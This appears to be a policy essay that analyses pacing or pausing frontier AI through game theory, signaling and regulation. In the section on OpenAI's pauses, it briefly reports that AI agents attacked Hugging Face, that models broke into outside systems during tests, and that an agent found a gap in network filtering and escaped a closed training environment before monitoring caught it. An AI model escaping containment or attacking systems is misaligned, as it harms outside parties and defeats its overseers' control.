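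The White House accord fits this prediction. It requires nobody to slow down, and Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had both rejected a slowdown, signed it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to work on its successors is a second example. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may have had other reasons to start with a short wait, but a company can accept a longer one if it expects the law to bind its rivals too.

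The members could also agree that the pause begins only when every developer near the frontier has signed, and ends if one leaves. In the table, a developer that left the group of five would then get 4.5 instead of 16.5. But like the threat to resume racing, the threat to end the pause hurts those who carry it out. The four who remain would get 9 by continuing the pause without the fifth and only 4.5 by ending it, so the fifth may not believe them.

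The model omits two factors that matter for AI. First, developers outside the agreement benefit from the lower risk and also take customers and staff from those inside it, so leaving is more attractive than the table suggests. Second, risk may not depend on the total amount of slowing. If any one frontier developer could cause a disaster, three companies that slowed down would achieve little while two others kept racing. But those three could achieve nearly as much as a full agreement if every developer outside it were a year behind.

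### Whom agreements and statutes reach

A voluntary agreement to pause can cover its signatories' work in any country. If Google signed one, it could apply to the company's researchers in London and its data centers in Asia, and a foreign company could sign on the same terms. But the agreement would not bind developers that declined to sign or companies founded afterward.

A statute binds every developer in its territory, including newcomers and companies that lobbied against it. Domestic developers can no longer choose to be outsiders, and in the coalition model this is a statute's largest advantage over an agreement. They can still move the work abroad. Congress can regulate what American companies do in other countries, but courts presume that a law applies only at home unless Congress clearly states otherwise. A ban on large training runs that didn't clearly cover foreign work would therefore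 let a company continue on chips rented in another country. Training at a distance is already practical. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese labs reach American computing power through foreign data centers.

Legislators can influence foreign developers by controlling access to domestic customers. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world if they sell their models in the EU. Congress could similarly ban the sale in the United States of any model trained in breach of a pause. Foreign companies would then have to comply unless they were content to do without American customers. A sales ban would also do little against open-weight models.

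### How long a lead lasts

Suppose outsiders are L months behind the paused group. If outsiders advance at rate r and the paused group at rate s, where 1 is normal speed, the lead lasts L / (r − s) months. When outsiders advance at normal speed, a three-month lead lasts three months if the paused group stops completely and six months if it continues at half speed. If both groups advance at the same rate, the lead never runs out.

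Estimates of the lead depend on what is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI measured only cybersecurity skills and found open-weight models six to seven months behind. Anthropic has described a future in which the United States closes loopholes in its export controls and stops rivals from copying its models, which The Decoder says would result in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

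| Estimate | Lead in months | Lasts at a full stop | At half speed | At 80% of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general benchmarks | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 | 6–7 | 12–14 | 30–35 |
| Anthropic's scenario with tighter controls | 12–24 | 12–24 | 24–48 | 60–120 |

The first two rows compare released models. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so their research lead is probably longer than those rows show. But if only some American companies agree to pause, the relevant lead is over the nearest American company outside the agreement, and it may be a few weeks.

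The formula also assumes that outsiders make progress by themselves, but some learn from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, The Decoder reported. The figures suggest a large operation, but they don't measure how much it sped up the three companies' progress. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it campaigns for tighter controls on China.

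Outsiders can catch up with the leaders by copying them, but they need their own research to move ahead. The table therefore shows only when outsiders catch up. For example, if an outsider gets 40% of its speed from copying and the leaders stop for five months with a three-month lead, the outsider catches up after three months. It then continues at 60% of its old speed and ends the pause 1.2 months ahead, rather than the two months it would have gained at full speed. A pause on releases gives outsiders less to copy. If the leaders stop only training and sell stronger models they have already trained, outsiders can keep learning from those models.

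### Whether the lead limits pacing

Amodei has long viewed the U.S. lead over China as time that companies can use for safety work. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that export controls might put the United States two years ahead, and that companies could spend six months of that time making their systems safe. Berkowitz quotes the September 2026 essay's claim that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have". According to the essay, if they slowed by more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and endanger national security. Amodei's November essay rejects a pause altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

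Under the formula, a full stop uses up a three-month lead five times as fast as a cut to 80% of normal speed, which is why Amodei can reject a halt and still favor pacing. He also argues that the two sides could agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. ABC News quotes him as saying that each would give up little strategic advantage by moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

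In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) says Amodei bases his limit on the wrong measure. He thinks the roughly nine-to-one American advantage in computing power matters more than a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On those figures, the American lab could slow to about 53% of full speed and still keep up with the Chinese one.

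Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, greater computing power would protect the United States by letting it run far more copies. If the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1, China might use half a unit for research. The United States could match that and have 8.5 units left for running AI systems, 17 times China's remaining half. But Parrack recognizes that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. A Chinese national project would then face each American lab separately, and the 3.5-to-1 advantage would shrink or disappear.

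If American labs already worked 1.9 times as fast, their lead should be growing, yet Raschka puts the best Chinese model only about three months behind. Copying could explain this, as could the fact that following is easier than leading. Parrack warns that distillation or stolen model weights could wipe out much or all of the lead overnight. If so, an American lab might do more for its lead by spending a month on security than on faster research. Pacing may also set labs back less than the formula implies, because OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to forced pauses, failed training runs and a canceled release.

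Others criticize Amodei's claim for opposite reasons. David Sacks argued that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Leavy (2026) makes the same objection in the title of an opinion piece, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

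Bauschard's questions are fair, because the answer affects how much of its lead a country can safely give up. If being a month behind is harmless, the country can give up a lot. It can give up only a little if a small lead quickly becomes permanent, as it might through recursive self-improvement. Racing is also most dangerous in that case.

### What rivals did during OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI provided two small tests of how rivals behave when a leading developer stops. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its then-unreleased model Astra might have crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety rules, so it suspended the model's training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement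 learning on models it planned to release. Some of this work had resumed by then, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). He still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on sale, and customers were using it so much that OpenAI ran short of computing power. Rivals thus had little time to win customers over.

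Meta's reaction was the least sympathetic. Around the time of the announcement, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay arguing that companies should spread superintelligent AI as widely as possible instead of leaving it with a few companies or governments. Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful, because its models had broken into outside systems during safety tests. Beijing Business Today reported that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. Two leading labs thus cut back some training in the same period without an agreement to do so. Each was responding to its own incidents, so this is poor evidence that one lab's pause persuades another to stop.

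OpenAI was also behind commercially when it slowed down. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, according to Liu. In the race experiments described earlier, players who fell behind tended to choose speed over safety. OpenAI slowed down instead, but its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so carrying on as before would have been unusually damaging to its reputation.

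The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a supposedly closed training environment found a gap in the network filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. On 28 September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but, OpenAI's head of safety systems said, "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

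No other developer announced a matching halt. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), Zuckerberg repeated his opposition to an industrywide slowdown on 26 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its research, the pause would have used up only about an eighth of a three-month lead. A rival would hardly have had time to plan and train a model in response, so the episode cannot show how other developers would respond to a six-month pause.

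OpenAI's pause shows how slowly rivals can learn what a paused company is doing. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 25 September, five days after the escape. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, it announced on 23 October that training had resumed, about three weeks after the pause ended. Under an agreed pause, the same delay would give a developer that broke the agreement a three-week head start.

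OpenAI later said the decision had hurt its competitive position. It has since proposed shared rules that would require developers to show, at set levels of capability, that their safeguards are adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

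### The American companies that declined

Meta is the main American developer to have rejected the September call. Zuckerberg said each company must make sure its own technology is safe, and that competition and the law already push it to do so. He does not object to a company stopping on its own. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).

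Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for ordinary faults than for disasters. A company whose assistant deletes customers' files will lose those customers and may have to compensate them. But it could not pay for damage that exceeded the company's value, and customers cannot punish it for dangers in a model it uses only internally.

Staying out also reduced Meta's legal exposure. The September class action does not name Meta, and Constantin (2026) observed in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that its plaintiffs make much the same argument about competition as Zuckerberg. Under current antitrust law, a developer that stays out of an agreed slowdown is therefore free to continue and safer from lawsuits. A legislated pause would remove both advantages.

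Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further than Zuckerberg and said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing developers, so it would lose business in a long training pause regardless of which one was ahead.

Microsoft and Amazon have less reason than Meta to exploit a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic, because each owns large stakes in both labs. Either company could gain by catching up during the pause but would lose on its investments. Siegler noted that in the summer the heads of both companies said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier, though both still had teams trying to build frontier models.

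### China and the US-China talks

No leading Chinese developer joined the September call, and Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Chinese newspapers followed OpenAI's pauses closely. Liu reported in Yicai that some online commenters asked what evidence outsiders could see that OpenAI had met its own safety standard, while others suspected that labs might start to blame safety when a training run had gone badly. Liu wondered whether a company would delay its models for risks nobody had fully measured while its rivals were speeding up. A Chinese developer deciding whether to match an American pause would have the same doubts and even less access to the facts.

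After President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel could help each government learn of a dangerous event in the other country, but neither could use it to check whether a laboratory has stopped training.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice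 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. ABC News reported that Amodei has ranked possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. The talks have not yet produced a published agreement on any of these. Until they do, Chinese developers remain outside any American pause, whether the companies agree to it or Congress orders it.

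## What others infer from who calls for the pause

When a lab calls for a halt, or even for slower development, other people have to guess why. Its leaders may have seen something alarming in models that nobody else can test. They may want to preserve their company's lead. Or they may expect a strict law and hope that a milder measure will satisfy the people demanding it. A company can have several of these motives at once. Rivals that believe in the danger are more likely to stop too, while legislators who suspect a trick may refuse to write any law.

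### Warnings and what they cost

Economists call statements cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing and commits to nothing by making them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that listeners can still learn from cheap talk if their interests partly match the speaker's, but that the messages get vaguer as those interests diverge. Listeners can learn more from a costly signal. In the example used in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers can infer from a degree that somebody is able, even if the course taught nothing, as long as less able people would find it harder to finish.

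Suppose people outside a lab think there is a 30% chance that its leaders know of a serious danger. Leaders who know of one would call for a slowdown 90% of the time. Leaders who don't would still do so 60% of the time, because the call is good publicity. Hearing the call should then raise the estimate only to 39%. Suppose the lab instead stops training for several months, which its leaders would do 50% of the time if they knew of a danger and 5% of the time if they didn't. The estimate should then rise to 81%.

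A halt convinces others that a lab sees danger only if it costs the lab more than the lab gains by convincing them. Let B be that gain, through goodwill or a favorable law, and let V be the value the lab's leaders place on stopping as protection against the danger. A lab that sees no danger will stop only if the cost is below B, while a frightened lab will stop if the cost is below B + V. If B is $1 billion and V is $3 billion, a halt that costs $2 billion is convincing because only a frightened lab would accept it, but one that costs $500 million is not, since either lab would.

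If a lab asks for something valuable along with its warning, such as an antitrust exemption, B rises and the lab has to give up more to be convincing. V is small for a lab that stops alone, since its rivals may build the dangerous model anyway. Even a frightened lab may therefore keep going, so others learn more from a lab that stops than from one that doesn't.

### Protecting a lead

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts competitors so much that the market price rises by more than the company's average cost. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. A safety rule that cost every developer $100 million a year would take about 0.2% of that, but 20% from a developer with $500 million in revenue. Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting smaller companies,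 as California does from its stricter duties.

A pause protects a leader more directly. If every lab stops training, customers choose among existing models, and the company with the best ones keeps its position without paying for the next generation. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (Swanson, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, describes the ultimate threat as a partnership between government and the big AI companies "under the guise of safety". According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Huang and Zuckerberg similarly fear a small group of gatekeepers. But they have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are racing and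 Meta is trying to catch up.

This explanation fits Anthropic better than the companies that agreed with Anthropic. OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue, so it had little reason to want the ranking frozen. OpenAI might still gain from rules that keep smaller developers out, but in that case we would expect it to care more about the rules than about the slowdown.

Self-interested and sincere supporters often want the same law. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for what the bootleggers also wanted.

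Finding a bootlegger behind a law is a reason to look at its details, though it doesn't show that the law is bad. Bootleggers and Baptists want different provisions. A Baptist, for example, would also want the police to go after illegal sales. In AI, somebody worried about a disaster would want a pause to cover the leading lab's internal research, while somebody protecting a market position would care more about who needs a license.

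### Restraining oneself to stop a law

Companies may also hold back to make a law seem unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) as a game in which companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether organizing a campaign for a law is worth the effort, and if it organizes one, both sides try to influence what the law requires.

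Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and gains 6. If the companies voluntarily provide restraint worth 6, a law would add only 4, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile, and the companies avoid the last and probably most expensive part of the restraint. An accident that angers people might lower the cost of campaigning to 1, and the companies would then have to provide 9 to prevent a campaign. If campaigning cost 10 or more, they could provide nothing and still not face a campaign.

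In this example the public is no worse off than it would have been after paying for a campaign, and Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which everybody gains. They also found that companies cut toxic chemical releases more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The model predicts this if membership measures the threat of a law.

The result is less reassuring for a pause than for pollution. A company that has installed cleaner equipment will usually keep using it, but a lab can resume training as soon as its critics stop campaigning. The public may then get 6 for a few months and nothing afterwards, and have to organize again.

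### Conduct that separates the motives

A lab's words will sound much the same whatever its motive, so other people have to look at what it does.

| What to watch | If the lab fears the danger | If it is protecting a lead | If it is avoiding a stricter law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping alone | It may stop, if that would reduce the danger | It keeps going | It does enough to weaken support for the law |
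| Rules that burden it more than its rivals | It accepts them | It opposes them | It accepts them only if the likely alternative is worse |
| A bill stricter than its own proposal | It supports the bill or explains what would work better | Its view depends on whom the bill burdens most | It offers a milder substitute |
| The threat of a law fades | It continues its restraint | It still asks for rules that burden rivals | It relaxes |
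| New evidence shows that models are safer | It relaxes | It still asks for rules | It uses the evidence against the law |

The timing of a call is a weaker test of motive. Amodei published the September essay on pacing soon after AI agents had escaped their developers' control, which is consistent with fear of the danger. But Berkowitz reports that legislators were begging the House speaker to keep Congress in session and act on AI. He suggests that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "not on its terms". Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism in June, before either development, so neither can be the whole explanation.

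### The political reaction in September

Within a day of Amodei's essay, David Sacks wrote that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, the labs should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) quotes more of the post, in which Sacks accused the labs of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also proposed a test of their motives, writing that if they did not slow down by themselves, everyone would know that the call had been a bid for regulatory capture (control of the rules by the companies they are supposed to restrain) or an "election-season psyop".

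If a lab slows down without an exemption or a new law, as Sacks dared labs to do, its restraint is more convincing evidence that it wants a pause, because it has less to gain by pretending. But Sacks was wrong to treat a refusal as proof of bad faith. In the assurance game described earlier, a lab that sincerely wants everybody to stop still races if it expects the others to race.

Sacks also suggested a motive for the labs, writing that they "face massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. This motive still suggests that the labs see a danger, because a lab has little reason to fear such lawsuits unless it thinks its models could help cause the damage. But that danger is narrower than the loss of control that Amodei described.

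Trump told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", without saying who they were. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Vice President Vance acknowledged that AI had risks but said that so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like a Trojan horse. In the remarks that MPR News and ABC News quote, Trump offered no evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. The government could have checked whether they were by asking the labs to show what had alarmed them.

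When Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for legislation, he also said it had begun writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). A safety case is a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough. Altman said the older safety frameworks had focused on the release of finished models.

Since then, both labs have met part of the challenge by holding back without an exemption or a statute, OpenAI with its September pause and Anthropic with its training delay. OpenAI's pause is weak evidence of its leaders' beliefs, because almost any company would have stopped for a while after an agent escaped. Anthropic's delay had no such immediate cause and is probably stronger evidence. Its strength depends on what the company lost by delaying, so the delay can be informative even if it hardly postponed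 dangerous capabilities, as Lifland's model suggests.

Altman's tone also changed. On 5 October, six days after the companies signed the White House accord, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) presented his remarks as pushback against Anthropic's call for slower development. A lab that wanted only to avoid a law might relax after signing such an accord. But the risks Altman was willing to accept were misuse, scams and hacks, and a person could consistently accept those and still want to limit the pace of frontier development for fear of losing control of a model.

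### Sincere people with interests

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that commercial ambition distorts good intentions, and that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic. The company wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", whereas OpenAI had postponed its own share sale. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic went on to file its registration document with the securities regulator in October.

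Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would not be independent if funders who have invested in Anthropic paid them as much as its engineers earn. If they earned a fifth as much, the able ones would soon apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

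That is a good argument against relying on voluntary evaluators, but not against Amodei's full proposal, which also asks governments to require them. An evaluator who reported to an agency and drew a public salary would avoid much of the problem. Karpf's deeper point still holds. If the company that designs a check also decides when to revise it, other people have to trust that company just when its interests conflict with its promises. A statute takes that decision away from the company, although companies can lobby over the text.

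Anthropic's leaked bill is the best evidence that a lab that sincerely fears the danger may also try to shape the law in its own favor. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and warns that passing Anthropic's version could forestall stronger rules. The model of Maxwell and colleagues would predict this, except that here the milder substitute is itself a law.

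Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that legislators had asked to see the company's published ideas as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft need not be a company's ideal bill. But because a first offer sets the starting point for negotiation, he infers that Anthropic was roughly content with the compromise in its draft.

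Cimino's explanation accounts for what the draft omitted, but not for why it would have overridden existing state laws. On the other hand, in his November essay Amodei calls for a federal law that leaves states free to go further, and for a capability limit that the leading developer would reach first. A company interested only in protecting its lead would be unlikely to choose that limit, though a rich company can better afford the safeguards needed to go beyond it. By then, suspicion of the company's motives had already taken hold. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

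### When somebody else makes the call

Nine days before Amodei's essay, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California asked every frontier lab to agree on a slowdown. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify.

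The five legislators have no market share to protect, and they were inviting companies to do work that legislators might have claimed for themselves. They said they did this because AI was moving faster than government could. They also tried to keep the labs' restraint from weakening the case for law, writing that they did not see the framework "as a replacement for robust actions" by states, the federal government or international bodies. However, legislators may want votes or publicity, and they know little about unreleased models. These five cited only public incidents, so their call is good evidence that public facts worry informed officials, but it adds little about what the labs know privately.

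Employees know much more, and many also own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them money. But signing *Pacing the Frontier* probably carried little risk for most of them, because OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the petition, as Semafor reported. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, sent a stronger signal in September by giving up a job at Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

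Employees can also change what the labs believe about each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A lab that would stop only if it expected its rivals to stop is more willing to trust them when it sees their own researchers call for a pause. Schulman's signature can have this effect even if the public learns nothing new from it.

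Scientists outside the companies usually have the least commercial interest in the outcome, but they also have the least access. They can assess published research and incidents but cannot report what an unreleased model does. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Critics could not plausibly accuse them of protecting a market lead, but can still say that fame or long commitment to a cause has affected their judgment.

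A speaker's apparent motive affects how persuasive he is. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave people an interview about the powers of the courts. A convicted criminal persuaded more people when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones, because he seemed to be speaking against his own interest. A chief executive who asks to slow down might expect the same advantage, but Vance and Sacks removed it by arguing that the request served the labs.

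### What voluntary programs have achieved

The chemical industry has a long record of promising to restrain itself. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care program in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to adopt codes on pollution and safety. In its early years, the program had no outside audits and no explicit penalties.

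King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the program, and after it began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

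Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied a longer period, 1988 to 2001, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference amounts to several years of progress. Both results concern pollution, and the program may have done better on other things, such as preventing accidents.

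The lesson for AI is that people can infer little about a company from its signing a promise without checks or penalties, and that careless companies may find such a promise especially attractive. The program also did not prevent legislation. In 1990 Congress tightened the Clean Air Act, adding rules for toxic air pollutants and chemical accidents.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) provides more direct evidence that restraint can weaken demand for a law. In its experiments, voters, activists and government officials all became less likely to want stricter government rules after learning that companies had adopted modest environmental programs of their own. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

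If people react the same way to AI, an agreed pause that all the labs joined would weaken support for a statute more than a single lab stopping alone would. Full participation makes a pause more effective, and it would also make the pause more likely to forestall a law. But people may respond differently to AI because they fear a disaster, not only pollution, and can't see whether a company has kept its word.

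### Whom the public trusts

Americans distrust companies and the government about equally on AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among AI experts, the figures were 55% for companies and 53% for the government. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in 2024.

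A Bentley University and Gallup survey from May 2025 found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023. Trust in governments varies widely between countries. A 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries found that a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States.

People may still want rules from a government they don't much trust. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. They also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

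These answers suggest that the public would be suspicious of a pause run only by the labs, and not much happier with one run only by officials. Independent inspection could increase trust in either kind. The surveys came before the September call, so they can't show whether it made people trust the labs more or less. The questions were also about rules in general, and someone who accepts slower development may still object when a particular pause delays a medical tool or puts a relative out of work.

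### Whether restraint can lead to a law

Voluntary restraint might also make a law easier to pass by showing that companies can afford to comply. *A Signaling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008) models a government that doesn't know how much a stricter rule would cost. A company that can comply cheaply does more than the law requires, which persuades the government to impose the rule on everybody, including rivals with higher costs, and the company profits. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would fit this model, since Anthropic admitted them first and asked governments to make its rivals do the same.

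Within a day of the September call, politicians had drawn both conclusions from it, treating the companies' willingness as a reason to leave the matter to them and as a reason to legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, and opposed a moratorium because China would catch up. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said Congress should act to slow development down, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". Both may have said what they already believed, so their remarks are better evidence of how legislators can use such a call than of whether it changed any minds.

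California's record supports both claims. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own. Later that year Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The companies' practice gave legislators something workable to copy, and the law went only a little further.

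Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build better ones could have the same effect. If Congress copied it instead of requiring the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants, the company's voluntary rule would have helped both to bring about a law and to keep it weak.

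## How investors respond

Investors also have to guess how seriously to take a call for slower development, and they trade on their guesses. Share prices therefore partly reflect how likely investors think a halt is and how much they expect it to cost, though the two are hard to separate.

### What a share price can reveal

Suppose a chipmaker would be worth V without a halt, and a halt would destroy a fraction L of that value. If investors put the probability of a halt at p, the company is worth about V(1 − pL). When p rises, the share price falls by a fraction roughly equal to the increase in p times L. If a halt would cut the chipmaker's value by 30% and its share price falls 3%, the implied probability of a halt has risen by about 10 percentage points.

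This shortcut is accurate when p starts low. If investors already put the chance of a halt at 20%, the price is already 6% below V, and a further 3% fall implies that p has risen by 9.4 points. A larger problem is that nobody knows L, the share of its value the company would lose in a halt. The same 3% fall implies a rise in p of about 30 points if L is 10%, but only 5 points if L is 60%. News can also change investors' estimates of L and p at once.

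How much chipmakers lose depends on which activity stops. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026), distinguishes later releases, slower growth in training, and cuts to spending on data centers. A later release doesn't reverse chip purchases already made, and the extra safety testing uses chips too. Running fewer training runs may not reduce demand either, because a company that replaces four runs a year on 100,000 chips with two on 200,000 may use as much computing power as before. Chipmakers lose most if their customers stop building data centers.

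In an event study, a researcher tries to isolate the effect of one piece of news on a share's price. The researcher uses earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the wider market, then subtracts that normal movement from the share's actual movement on the day of the news. The remainder, called the abnormal return, matters only if it is large compared with the share's usual daily swings. For example, if chip shares normally move twice as far as the market, and they fall 5.9% on a day when the market falls 0.5%, the abnormal return is −4.9%.

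Other news on the same day can distort the measured effect of an announcement on share prices, as can a leak or rumor that lets investors trade beforehand. If the announcement also lowered the whole market, subtracting the market's return removes part of the effect. Adding more companies doesn't help much when they all respond to the same announcement, because thirty chipmakers' shares falling together is closer to one observation than to thirty.

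### The first trading day after the call

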